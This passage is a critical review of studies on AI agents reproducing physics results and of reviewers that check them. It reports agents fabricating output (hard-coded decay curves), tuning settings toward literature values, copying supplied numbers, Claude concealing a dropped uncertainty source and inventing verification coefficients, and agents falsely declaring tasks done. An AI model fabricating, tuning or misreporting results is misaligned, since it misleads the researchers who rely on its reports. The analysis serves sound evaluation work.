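These models are now several generations old, but newer ones still struggle to reproduce published results. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), an October benchmark from UniPat AI, has 93 reproduction tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. It tested ten agents, including GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 49 of 50 theory problems in TheoPhysEval. The best agent fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. Average partial scores ranged from 28% to 59%. Success depends heavily on the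 type of calculation, though. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent matched 75.8% of 571 published values to within 5%.

### Data that no calculation produced

Qiu and colleagues describe two ways in which the PRBench agents failed, and the more worrying one is fabrication. Typically, the agent writes a plausible simulation that crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly. The agent then fills the output files with hard-coded numbers or values from a simplified formula or hand-fitted curve, without looking for the cause of the problem. The files look normal because they have the right columns and format.

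One task involved chains of interacting quantum spins. Each added spin-½ particle doubles the number of joint states, so a chain of 40 has about a trillion. The density matrix renormalization group, a standard method for such chains, makes the problem manageable by keeping only the states that matter most. It first builds the chain piece by piece in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along the finished chain to improve its choice of states.

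The agent's program had a function for the sweeps, but it only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the figures plotted exponential decay formulas with preset decay constants instead of the simulation's output. Many quantities in spin chains decay exponentially with distance, so the curves had a believable shape, but the values in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

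The task instructions had forbidden this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of early instructions in a long run. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the instruction later. They report fabrication in "several tasks" but do not count the runs, so PRBench gives no fabrication rate. The grader that looked for fabrication was a language model and may have missed some cases, and the paper does not report how often it agreed with human graders.

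### A correct description and a wrong program

The other failure is that the agent translates the method into code incorrectly. It names the right equations and writes a substantial program, but the program calculates something else. Qiu and colleagues say this happens frequently, but again give no count.

In a nuclear physics task, the agent had to calculate the energy levels of protons and neutrons in a nucleus. Each particle moves in a field that all the others create, so the field depends on the states it determines. The Skyrme–Hartree–Fock method therefore starts from a guess at the field, calculates the particles' states, works out a new field from those states, and repeats until the field stops changing. The agent calculated the states only once, in a fixed field.

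Its results for the total binding energy and the radius of the nucleus were reasonably good, but the energies of the individual levels were off by 6 to 14 MeV, far outside the 0.5 MeV tolerance. A reviewer who checked only the binding energy and radius would probably have approved the work.

Smaller mistakes did as much damage. In a task on ultrashort laser pulses, the agent left out a step that puts the data in the right order for a Fourier transform. This moved the centre of the pulse from time zero to −500 femtoseconds, and the relevant part of the signal came out almost zero. In a calculation on quarks, the agent read the symbol k as a parameter common in modern software, but the older paper used it for a different quantity.

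Most such programs finish without an error message, a problem discussed in the next section. According to Qiu and colleagues, the agents almost never traced a strange result to its cause, and rarely tested their code on a simple case with a known solution. Some failures had practical causes, such as running out of memory or time, so a low score does not always mean the agent got the physics wrong.

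### Iron: a good match from a bad setting

The agents in the next study did run real calculations. The trouble there was how one of them chose its settings.

When a current flows through magnetised iron, part of it drifts sideways, even without an external magnetic field. The *anomalous Hall conductivity* measures the size of this sideways current for a given electric field, and its sign gives the direction. *From Experiments to Expertise* (Huang, 2026) uses a literature value of about −751 siemens per centimetre (S/cm) for iron.

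Huang had Claude Opus 4.6 calculate this quantity three times, each time in a fresh session. Only a database of the agent's own notes carried over between runs. The results were −1100, −846.2 and −771.5 S/cm, so the error relative to the literature value fell from 46.5% to 12.7% and then to 2.7%. The notes clearly saved work. In the first run the agent spent about three hours finding out why the calculation kept returning zero, and the later runs avoided the problem because the notes contained the solution.

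But the third run also left behind bad advice. The calculation uses two programs. The first computes the quantum states of the electrons, and the second, Wannier90, replaces them with a smaller set of functions, which reduces the computation needed to find the conductivity. Within a range of energies called the *frozen window*, this smaller set has to reproduce the original states exactly. Outside the window it only approximates them. The setting `dis_froz_max` fixes the upper edge of the window.

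The conductivity depends heavily on states near the Fermi energy, the level up to which electrons fill the available states. In this calculation it was about 17.5 electronvolts (eV), so the window should extend well above that. The agent tried four values:

| Upper edge of the window | Conductivity |
|---|---|
| 17 eV | −921 S/cm |
| 17.5 eV | −668 S/cm |
| 18.5 eV | −628 S/cm |
| 20 eV | −626 S/cm |

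A numerical result has *converged* with respect to a setting when moving the setting further hardly changes the result. Raising the end of the window from 17 to 17.5 eV changes the conductivity by 253 S/cm, while raising it from 18.5 to 20 eV changes the conductivity by 2 S/cm. The table therefore supports a window that ends at 18.5 eV or higher.

The agent instead set the window at 17 eV, sampled the electron states more finely where they contribute most, changed one further option and got −771.5 S/cm. It then noted that 17 eV had given the best result and recommended keeping the value low. Huang attributes the good match to two errors that happened to cancel. None of the seven calculations listed for that run combines the finer sampling with a window at 20 eV, so we don't know what a fully converged calculation would have given. It might well have been further from the literature value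 than −771.5 S/cm.

Web search was off during these runs and the prompt stated only the scientific task, so the literature value presumably came from the agent's training.

### What it took for a reviewer to object

Huang then tested whether a reviewer would catch the bad advice. The reviewer was the same model in a separate session, so this was a self-check, though somewhat removed from the original work. The error was hard to catch because every number in the note was correct and only the conclusion was wrong.

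The first versions of the review failed, and Huang added instructions to deal with each failure:

| Added instruction | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Give a web address and an exact excerpt for each source | Reviewers claimed to have verified the note but relied on memory |
| Judge the data and the conclusion separately | Correct data made a wrong conclusion look sound |
| Search for the recommendation itself | Reviewers searched only for the general topic |
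| Download the input files of published examples | Reviewers looked at explanatory pages and missed the actual settings |
| Accept no middle ground between correct and incorrect | Reviewers confirmed a faulty note with caveats |

Before Huang added the last instruction, one reviewer had downloaded the official Wannier90 tutorial file for iron and found the setting at 30 eV, which directly contradicted the note. The reviewer attributed the difference to the tutorial's *pseudopotential*, a simplified model of the inner part of an atom, and confirmed the note with reservations. The new instruction led later reviewers to reject the note. The replacement note recommends at least 20 eV and says that the good match at 17 eV came from cancelling errors.

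This helps explain why reviews fail, but it is weak evidence of how well the final version works, because Huang knew which note was wrong and kept adding instructions until reviewers rejected it. The account of the review gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for other notes. Ruling out a middle ground could easily produce false alarms, as the stricter prompt did for Llama3-8B in the study of self-checks described earlier. Of the 15 notes from the three iron runs, 13 were fully correct, so a reviewer with a 15% false alarm rate would reject about two correct notes, the same as the number of faulty ones.

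### Why six later runs repeated the mistake

Huang gave the corrected notes to six new agents and had them recalculate the iron conductivity. All six chose 17 eV. In most of these runs, the notes the agent saw included the correction, so failed searches can't fully explain the choice.

In its written reasoning, one agent noted that the tutorial used 30 eV, and that 17 eV had given −921 S/cm without the finer sampling and −771.5 S/cm with it. It then chose 17 eV "since it produced the strongest conductivity value of -771.5 S/cm". However, −921 S/cm is the stronger value, and −771.5 S/cm stood out because it was close to the literature value.

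The likely reason is that the notes still contained the −771.5 result along with the settings that had produced it. Huang found that the agents took the setting from the best earlier result and ignored the warning about it. The reviewer had corrected the advice, but the successful-looking example was still there to copy. (How often solvers change an answer after a correct objection is the subject of the later test on 4,181 problems.)

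A calculation for nickel supports this explanation. The agent had the same corrected notes but no earlier nickel result to imitate. It started with the window at 20 eV, a sensible setting, and got 2,079 S/cm, within 1% of the literature value Huang used. The choice of setting is stronger evidence than the close match, which means little because published values for nickel range from about 2,000 to 2,400 S/cm and Huang concedes that errors may have cancelled here as well.

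The corrected notes also seem to have saved effort on nickel. The agent that had them launched the calculation three times without a failure, while an agent with the uncorrected notes needed nine launches, five of which failed. Each figure comes from a single run. A more direct test, which Huang does not report, would be to repeat the iron calculation with the −771.5 result removed from the notes or labeled as unconverged.

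### A physicist checks the work himself

*Vibe Physics* (Schwartz, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, documents invented results in a much longer project. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a particle physics calculation over two weeks, instructing it only by text. The calculation was meant to predict part of the distribution of a number that describes the shape of the debris from electron–positron collisions.

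The first draft looked professional, and its plots matched expectations. Schwartz read it closely, questioned a suspicious term, and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. Later Claude produced a convincing plot with an uncertainty band. It had dropped one of the three sources of uncertainty Schwartz had asked for because that source looked too large, and had then altered the curve to make it smoother. By then, Claude no longer found any errors when asked to double-check its work.

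Claude also wrote documents that were supposed to verify its formulas but contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. The most serious error was in the central formula, which Claude had taken from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed this at first and needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Finding the error was the hard part in this case, since Claude correctly rederived the faulty part once he pointed it out.

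Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations. The models caught some of each other's mistakes, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. He considered agreement among all three a good sign but found a few places where all three had missed terms. He says the models had not caught the worst errors before the work reached him. He doesn't count the errors or say what share each reviewer found, so a detection rate can't be calculated from his account.

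### Fabricating, copying, tuning and comparing

Suppose an agent reports an anomalous Hall conductivity of −751 S/cm for iron, which exactly matches the literature value. It could have obtained that number in four ways.

The agent may have **fabricated** the number, with no calculation behind it. Examples are the curves for the spin chain and the coefficients in Claude's verification documents. A fabricated number can differ from the published one as long as it looks plausible.

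**Copying** means presenting a number from the paper, or from files that came with it, as the agent's own result. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which covers machine-learning research rather than physics, found that copying was the main failure in 9 of 400 runs. In those runs, the agent's own result missed the target, and the agent instead reported a number supplied with the paper's code.

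An agent **tunes** a result when it runs a real calculation but changes the settings, or picks among several runs, until the outcome matches the known value. Claude did this with Schwartz's plots. The iron agent did a milder version, openly recording all its trials and then preferring the one that agreed with the literature. Physicists can legitimately fit parameters to known data, but they say they have done so and don't count the agreement as confirmation.

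To compare its result with a known value legitimately, the agent first chooses the method and numerical settings for reasons that do not depend on that value, then reports the difference, however large. For iron, the agent could have reported −626 S/cm with the window at 20 eV, noting the 17% gap from the literature value and that finer sampling was still to come.

A reviewer cannot tell from the final number which of these happened, but often can from a good record. The record needs to include every reference value with its source, and every run in order, even abandoned ones, with its code, settings and raw output. It should also link each reported number to the run and script that produced it, and give the reason for each important setting.

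| | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Fabricating | No run produces the number, or the script behind a figure never uses the simulation's output |
| Copying | The number appears in a source, but the agent's own runs give a different value or none |
| Tuning | Several runs with different settings, and no reason for the final choice except the match |
| Comparing | Convergence tests or other independent reasons for the settings, and a stated difference from the known value |

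The agent should not be able to edit this record. Salunkhe and colleagues had an auditor trace each reported number back to the command that produced it, but they acknowledge that the agents could have rewritten the logs the auditor read.

Rerunning an agent's code exposes numbers that no program produced. *PAPERBENCHX* deletes the agent's output, runs the submitted program again from scratch and grades only what the new run produces. It also requires data to support any claim that a result has converged. However, a script with a decay curve written into it will draw the same curve every time, so the reviewer also has to read the code. The reviewer can also change a physical input, such as the strength of the interaction between the spins, and check whether the curve changes.

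Rerunning the calculation does not detect tuning, because the same settings will give −771.5 S/cm again. The reviewer also can't tell from a log whether the agent had the literature value in mind when it chose those settings. However, the reviewer can set the literature value aside and check which setting the four trials for iron support. They support 18.5 eV or more, and there is no reason in the table to choose 17 eV.

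## Code that runs and gives the wrong number

A code tool prevents arithmetic errors, but the solver can still enter a wrong input, choose equations that don't describe the problem, or misread the output. The Olympiad agent in a later section had code switched off for calculation, so it could make arithmetic errors too.

Running the program exposes some of these errors but not others. Park, Chung and colleagues illustrate this in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) with molecular dynamics, which calculates the motion of atoms in short time steps. If the task requires steps of 2 femtoseconds, an agent that uses 1 femtosecond makes a *benign* error, which wastes computing time but leaves the result valid. Steps of 10 femtoseconds crash the simulation, which is a *loud* error. Steps of 3 femtoseconds cause a *silent* error, in which the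 simulation finishes and the data look plausible but the thermodynamics are wrong.

Park and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that only inspecting the script can catch silent errors. In their own example, repeating the run with shorter steps would change the result, which would also reveal the error. But someone has to think of repeating the run, and the agents Qiu and colleagues tested rarely looked into odd results.

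### A radius 22% too large

A convention can be wrong without affecting how smoothly a program runs. Lei (2026), in *FUSION*, gives an example from nuclear physics, the scattering of neutrons from zirconium-90. FUSION is a collection of instructions, examples and scripts that a coding agent can load to operate 20 nuclear-physics programs. One of these, FRESCO, needs a formula for the force between the neutron and the nucleus. A standard choice, the Koning–Delaroche potential, uses the radius

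R = r₀·A^(1/3)

where A is the number of protons and neutrons in the target and r₀ is a fitted constant. FRESCO instead calculates

R = r₀·(a^(1/3) + A^(1/3))

where a is the same number for the projectile. For a neutron a is 1, and the cube root of 90 is 4.48, so the radius comes out 5.48/4.48 = 1.22 times too large. The user has to switch off the extra term by setting a to zero in the input file. Otherwise FRESCO still prints a smooth curve of scattering against angle, and no warning.

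The usual checks miss this error. The units are right, and a 22% error is too small to stand out in a magnitude check. Refining the numerical grid only makes the solution to the wrong problem more precise, and a second program would agree with the first if it used the same wrong radii. In Lei's recorded session, three independent solvers given the same input agreed to about 0.0001 millibarns on a value of 1,299 millibarns. Lei points out that this agreement shows they solved the same problem, not that the result is accurate.

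FUSION adds two controls. The agent modifies an input file known to work instead of writing one from memory, and it must reproduce a known benchmark to a stated tolerance before reporting a result. In the recorded session, the agent switched off the extra term. It reported finding no measurements at the requested energy of 50 MeV, then repeated the calculation at 24 and 55 MeV, where data exist. The calculated values were on average 0.93 times the measured ones at 24 MeV and 0.995 times at 55 MeV. This comparison is a better test than agreement between solvers, because the measurements don't depend on the agent's choice of radius.

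But one successful session is weak evidence for the controls. Lei doesn't compare agents with and without FUSION or count how often a general-purpose agent gets the radius wrong, and no independent users had tested the system. The benchmarks test only whether the programs are installed correctly. TALYS, another of the programs, reproduced 1,419 of its 1,438 reference files byte for byte, but this doesn't show that a user has chosen suitable parameters, and any physics bug in the program would be in the reference files too.

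The better data concern the review of FUSION's own scripts. A second language model, which may run the code, reviews each set before release. For SMASH, a program that simulates heavy-ion collisions, the first round found 19 defects, and three of the next four found defects that earlier repairs had introduced. There were 30 defects in total, and reading the scripts revealed none of them, even when Lei did the reading. They showed up when someone ran the tests on a second machine, switched off safeguards one at a time or let the reviewer run the real program. These were software defects, though, and running the tests on a second machine would not expose a physics error such as a wrong radius, because the code would run equally well there.

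### Two hundred questions for a water-chemistry simulator

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents make such mistakes. PHREEQC calculates the chemistry of water, such as how much of a mineral dissolves in it. The benchmark has 200 four-option multiple-choice questions built from 21 scenarios. The agent writes an input file, runs PHREEQC, reads the output and picks an answer. In the setup shown here, it gets an outline of the output and chooses which parts to open.

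| Model | Accuracy without simulator | Accuracy with simulator | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 10 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 14 of 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 19 of 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 24 of 55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 32 of 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 23.5% | not given |

The simulator helped every model except Gemini, which gave no usable answer to 150 of the 200 questions, mostly because it ran out of steps. When Gemini received the output directly, cut to 100,000 characters, it scored 47.0%.

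The last column counts questions that a model got right without the simulator and wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues treat these losses as a hidden drawback of the tool, but guessing could explain most of them. A random guess is right a quarter of the time. If success without the simulator were unrelated to success with it, Opus would lose 16.5% of its 84 right answers, or about 14, and it did lose 14. GPT-5.4 would lose about 15, and it lost 19.

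A domain expert went through all 55 of GPT-5.4's errors.

| Error by GPT-5.4 | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong simulation set-up, high confidence | 33 |
| Right answer in the output but not used | 12 |
| Precision | 4 |
| Simulation failed | 3 |
| Wrong simulation set-up, low confidence | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

A reviewer that only checked whether the simulation ran would catch 3 of the 55. One that compared the chosen answer with the output could also catch the 12 in which the output contained the right value. To catch the 35 wrong set-ups, the reviewer would have to compare the input file with the question.

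Misusing the keyword "charge" in a PHREEQC input can give the wrong pH without causing an error. Water is electrically neutral, so the positive and negative charges in it must cancel. If the input marks a quantity such as the pH with "charge", PHREEQC adjusts that quantity until they do. In an earlier evaluation, Opus sometimes left the keyword out when PHREEQC should have calculated the pH. The program then used the pH in the input file, so an assumed value appeared in the output as if it had been calculated. GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake and let the program adjust the pH when the question didn't call for it.

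Opus and Sonnet tended to fail more visibly than the GPT models. About two thirds of their failures reached the 24-step limit, compared with 4% of GPT-5.4's and none of GPT-5.1's. In 58 of 91 logged GPT-5.2 failures, the simulation ran but the answer was still wrong, compared with 8 of 31 for Opus and 9 of 29 for Sonnet. The expert also found that GPT-5.4 made many more confident set-up errors than Opus. A long run can be a warning sign. In repeat tests of GPT-5.1, about half the answers reached in 5 to 11 steps were right, compared with only 1 of the 11 reached in 20 to 24 steps.

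These models are several generations old, and the shares also depend on the software around the model. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 72% in the researchers' own agent and 86% in OpenAI's Codex, although the two runs used different reasoning settings. Sonnet scored 80% in the researchers' agent and 60% in Claude Code. The multiple-choice format probably inflates all of these scores, because an agent can tell that something is wrong when its result matches none of the four options, a check that isn't available in a researcher's own calculation.

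*OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, reports the same pattern. In 18 of the 31 failures where the agent itself ended the task, it declared the work done despite a wrong setting or an export that lost information. It had checked the number of rows and the shape of the files, which reveals a missing file but not a wrong value.

### Re4: a reviewer that sees the output

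*Re4* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025) tested whether a reviewer helps when it can see both the program and its output. In this system, a consultant model suggests methods, a programmer model (the solver) writes the code, and a reviewer comments on the code and its output. The solver always revises twice. The main test used six standard problems, mostly in fluid flow, with 12 runs per problem. The reviewer could not see the reference solutions.

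| Solver | Programs that ran before review | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 84% |

The reviewer was always GPT-4.1-mini, so in the middle row the model was checking its own work. The gain there, 21 points, is nearly as large as the gains in the other two rows. For this kind of error, using a different model as the reviewer seems to add little.

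On a harder task, the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, GPT-5-mini produced no working program alone. With the consultant's plan, 1 of 11 programs ran (9.1%). After one round of review 5 of 11 ran (45.5%), and after two rounds 6 of 11 did (54.5%).

The comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect, however. The solver also received the error messages during revision, and it might have fixed many crashes from those alone. Cheng and colleagues cite another system, CodePDE, in which the share of working programs rose from 41.9% to 86.2% after the solver debugged its own code for up to four rounds. The two systems were tested on different problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A fair test of Re4's reviewer would need a comparison group of solvers that received the error messages but no reviewer comments.

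The table also counts a program as a success if it finishes without a bug and its output contains no "not a number" values, even if its answer is far off. On a problem where a moving lid drives the flow in a closed box, DeepSeek-R1's working programs had an average error of 18% after two rounds, although its best had an error below 1%. On a shock-wave problem, the average error of all three solvers rose slightly between the first and second rounds. These averages include only working programs, so a repaired program with a poor answer can raise the average even if no other program got worse.

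Some revisions did remove silent errors. DeepSeek-R1's first program for a flow through a channel ran, but it calculated the slopes at one end using values from the other, as if the channel were a closed loop. Later versions used only neighbouring values, and the solver's average error on this problem fell from 24% to 2%. We can't credit the whole improvement to that correction, because the revisions also changed how the program calculated the pressure, and the average covers other runs.

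Detecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed either. Another task used systems of equations so sensitive that tiny rounding errors can ruin the solution. The correct value of every unknown was 1, and the reviewer had access to the size of the errors in the results. After two rounds, between 43% and 57% of the solvers' methods had errors below the threshold of 0.01.

### PhysVEC: checking the program, then the physics

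The PhysVEC system separates the two questions that Re4's success rate combines. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, tested PhysVEC with four models on 100 tasks from 21 published articles. Each task was to reproduce a figure about systems of many interacting quantum particles.

The solver must write its program as a set of separate functions. A *programming verifier* tests each function alone, then combines them one at a time in the order the program calls them. In one example, the function that set up the lattice and the one that set up the starting state each worked alone but failed together because they used incompatible names for the particle states. Testing the functions separately can reveal several faults at once, whereas an ordinary run stops at the first crash.

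After up to eight rounds, all programs ran for most combinations of model and task type. More programs ran with the verifier than with no correction, with a loop that ran the program and fixed whatever crashed, or with that loop plus access to software manuals. Unlike the Re4 experiment, this one compares the verifier with simple debugging from error messages.

A *scientific verifier* next checks the physics by comparing the program with a list of requirements written by experts, running special cases with known answers, and testing whether the result has converged. In one special case, two particles of opposite spin can hop between two sites, with a hopping strength of 1 and no other forces. Each particle has a lowest energy of −1, so the lowest total energy must be −2. If the program mistakenly doubled the hopping strength, it would return −4, which is the kind of error that dimensional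 and magnitude checks miss.

The same special case does not reveal other errors. One program described 40 particles in a trap of the wrong depth. The two-site case has no trap, so it would return −2 whatever the depth. The scientific verifier found the error by comparing the program with the experts' list. A simpler agent made the same kind of mistake, and its program ran successfully but produced a figure with all the particles squeezed into a small region.

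Deng and colleagues tested the physics checks on only five of the 100 tasks, so the evidence for them is much weaker than for the programming checks. All four models completed more of the five tasks with PhysVEC than with the simpler agents, but a difference of one or two tasks could be luck. Experts also wrote the requirements and known answers for each task in advance. Writing these is less work than solving the task, but it gives the verifier information that an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have. Even with this help, the models sometimes failed to correct a physics error after several rounds.

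### Which checks reveal a silent error

A crash is obvious, and a simple test finds infinite or undefined values. The right check for the silent errors in this section depends on the error.

| Silent error | Refine the numerical settings | Run a case with a known answer | Compare the set-up with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 3 femtoseconds | reveals it | may reveal it | reveals it |
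| Nuclear radius 22% too large | misses it | reveals it if the case uses the same faulty convention | reveals it |
| Trap with the wrong depth | misses it | reveals it only if the case includes a trap | reveals it |
| Wrong value read from correct output | misses it | misses it | misses it |

For the last error, the reviewer has to go back to the output and find the value the question asks for.

Asking the agent to defend its result is a poor substitute for any of these checks. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended wrong simulation results with sophisticated, consistent arguments and only produced more justification when prompted further. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) recommends using fixed code instead of the language model for much of the work of building and checking simulations.

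Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, reports a larger test of automatic checks. The judge agent examines a problem before the run, for example to see whether the chosen numerical method will converge. Afterwards, it tests the result against physical limits. On 72 tasks from 12 outside scientists, the success rate was 53% without the checks and 89% with them. Yang also claims in the abstract that silent failures fell from 42% to 1.5% over 134 cases. This is harder to interpret, because the body of the paper gives 42% as the failure rate on the 12 problems used to design the checks, and 8 of the 72 outside tasks still failed with the checks in place.

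In one of Yang's examples, a program reconstructed a medical scan as if the scanner had covered 360 degrees, when it had covered 180. The image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which are physically impossible, so a one-line test would have flagged it. The wrong radius in FRESCO is not physically impossible in this way. Yang's error bounds hold only if the language model's written description of the problem is correct. None of these studies reports what share of silent errors a reviewer finds. That share is easier to measure in simulators with planted defects.

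## Reviewers on textbook problems: the PhysicsEval experiment

In PhysicsEval, Siddique and colleagues had reviewers check solutions to 1,962 textbook problems, and average scores went up. But the score measures the quality of a written solution, which can improve without anyone catching an error. Because textbook problems have known answers, they should still be a good place to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

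### Four ways to answer

The problems come from 20 textbooks, ranging from high school to university level, and the solutions come from physics forums and educational websites. Six models solved the test problems: DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o4-mini. Newer models now outperform all of them.

In the first condition, the solver's first answer was final. In the second, a self-check, the solver got its solution back with an instruction to act as a physics professor, look for mistakes and answer again. In the third, one reviewer, Qwen3-32B, listed probable mistakes, and the solver tried again only if the reviewer had listed any.

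The fourth condition used three reviewers and a filter:

1. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3-14B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 each read the problem and the solution. Working independently, they score the solution on six criteria and list its mistakes.
2. Qwen3-32B compares the three lists. It removes objections that it considers false or irrelevant and keeps those that are consistent across the reviewers.
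3. It also combines the reviewers' scores, with a weight of 50% for Phi-4, 30% for DeepSeek and 20% for Qwen3-14B. Siddique and colleagues chose these weights after reading reviews of 500 problems.
4. If any objection is left, the solver gets the list along with its earlier solution and writes a new one. Otherwise the first solution stands. The combined score plays no part in this decision, and there is only one round.

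Requiring reviewers to agree can remove many of the false alarms that a larger panel adds. If three independent reviewers each flag 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, as in the earlier example, and at least two must object, the panel flags 65% of wrong answers and only 3% of right ones. These figures are only a guide, because Qwen3-32B produces its own verdict instead of counting votes.

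The paper's sample conversation shows a false objection getting through. The problem gives a ring-shaped coil with an inductance L of 9.0 mH, a volume V of 0.0200 m³ and an average energy density u of 70.0 J/m³, and asks for the current. The total energy is uV = 1.40 J, which equals ½LI², so

I = √(2uV/L) = √(2 × 1.40 / 0.0090) ≈ 17.6 A

o4-mini gave this answer, and it is correct. The filtered feedback included the objection that the energy density varies across the coil. It does, but the average density multiplied by the volume gives the total energy however the energy is distributed. The conversation ends before o4-mini revises its solution, so we don't know whether the objection made the solution worse.

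### The averages and what they hide

These are the average scores of the six solvers, out of 100:

| Difficulty | No review | Self-check | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.96 | 89.98 | 90.83 | 91.78 |
| Medium | 79.21 | 80.38 | 81.10 | 81.48 |
| Hard | 66.20 | 67.06 | 67.18 | 68.23 |

On average, the benefit of three reviewers shrinks with difficulty, from 2.8 points on easy problems to 2.3 on medium ones and 2.0 on hard ones. Three reviewers recovered about a quarter of the points that solvers had lost on easy problems, but only 6% of those lost on hard ones. Siddique and colleagues nevertheless write that the benefit grows with difficulty, pointing to two solvers that gained over 7 points on hard problems.

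On hard problems, three solvers improved with three reviewers and three declined:

| Solver, hard problems | No review | Self-check | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Change with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 80.1 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 87.6 | +7.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.9 | 68.6 | 63.5 | 71.0 | +7.1 |
| o4-mini | 83.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 85.4 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 | 72.7 | −0.2 |
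| Gemma 3 27B | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.1 | 40.6 | −0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.2 | 54.0 | 57.9 | 52.1 | −3.1 |

Phi-4 accounts for more than half of the average gain at every difficulty level. Without it, the average gain from three reviewers is 1.3 points on easy and medium problems and 0.9 on hard ones. Phi-4 was also one of the three reviewers, so it was partly checking its own work. But DeepSeek-R1, which had a smaller version of itself on the panel, did not improve on hard problems, so a related reviewer does not guarantee a gain.

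Self-checks lowered the scores of o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick at all three difficulty levels. The largest drop was for o4-mini on easy problems, from 86.7 to 82.6. In a self-check, the solver has to write a new answer even when its first was right, so it has more chances to spoil a good solution than when a reviewer can approve the first answer.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. Siddique and colleagues tested significance only for o4-mini. Its overall score rose from 85.88 to 86.84 with three reviewers (p = 0.04). If review had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. With one reviewer, the score barely changed (p = 0.996). The researchers ran 14 tests without adjusting for multiple testing, so a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence of an improvement.

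The o4-mini figures also allow a rough estimate of the margin of error on hard problems, but the paper defines "hard" inconsistently. The results table uses levels 8 to 10 on a ten-point scale, or about 96 test problems. Another chart includes level 7, which raises the count to about 640 and fits o4-mini's overall averages better. If the other solvers' scores vary as much as o4-mini's, the margin is about 4 points for 96 problems and 1.6 points for 640. Under either definition, the gains for Phi-4 and QwQ are too large to be due to chance, but the drops for Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 could be. Whether chance could explain the changes for Llama and o4-mini depends on the definition.

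The paper's breakdown by topic is less reliable. It gives separate results for computational methods at three difficulty levels, although the test set contains only one problem on that topic.

### A better score is not a caught error

The score is a weighted average of six marks, each from 1 to 5. Mathematical accuracy counts for 30%, logical consistency for 25%, the choice of formulas and principles for 20%, completeness and assumptions for 10% each, and clarity for 5%. A solution with a wrong answer can score very well under these weights.

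In the photon problem, a solver that enters 550 metres instead of 550 nanometres gets a result a billion times too large. Under the marking instructions, a solution with a sound method but a minor calculation error or a wrong unit can get 4 out of 5 for mathematical accuracy. If the grader gives this solution that mark and full marks for everything else, it scores over 90, which is higher than the average score for easy problems without review.

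The overall score can also fall while the mathematics improves. After the self-check, o4-mini's mark for mathematical accuracy rose from 4.17 to 4.22, but completeness fell from 4.56 to 4.40 and clarity from 4.76 to 4.54. Its overall score fell by 1.3 points. Siddique and colleagues attribute the drop to completeness and clarity, but these have small weights and together lowered the score by less than a point. The gain in accuracy offset part of that, so most of the drop must have come from the other three criteria.

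Three reviewers raised the average accuracy mark only slightly more, to 4.24. A rise of 0.07 across 1,962 problems is about 137 points in total. That could mean that 137 solutions each gained one point, that 34 went from the lowest mark to the highest, or that several hundred improved and almost as many got worse.

Detection and false alarm rates would help tell these apart, but Siddique and colleagues don't report them or say how often the filter sent a solution back. The experiment must have produced much of the necessary data, since it created first solutions, lists of objections and revised solutions for the same problems. But someone would have to mark the answers right or wrong against a reliable key before calculating the rates.

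### The grader and its answer key

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, graded each solution by comparing it with the reference solution, which its instructions described as definitive. Siddique and colleagues checked some of the marks by hand and saw no bias, but they don't report how often the model agreed with human graders. Such agreement can't be assumed, because how well a language model marks physics depends heavily on the type of task, according to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026).

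Gemini had also tidied up the reference solutions, and people had checked only a small sample of the results. One printed as an example in Siddique and colleagues' paper is wrong. Heat is generated uniformly inside a wire of radius 5 mm whose surface is at 180 °C, and the problem asks for the temperature 3.5 mm from the centre. The answer key says 178.86 °C. But heat flows outwards from the wire, so the inside must be hotter than the surface. With the heating rate q = 5×10⁷ W/m³ and the conductivity k = 6 W/(m·K), the standard formula gives

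T = 180 + q(0.005² − 0.0035²)/(4k) ≈ 207 °C

The tidied solution even includes a remark that the calculation "needs correction", followed by an explanation that the equations were left unchanged as instructed.

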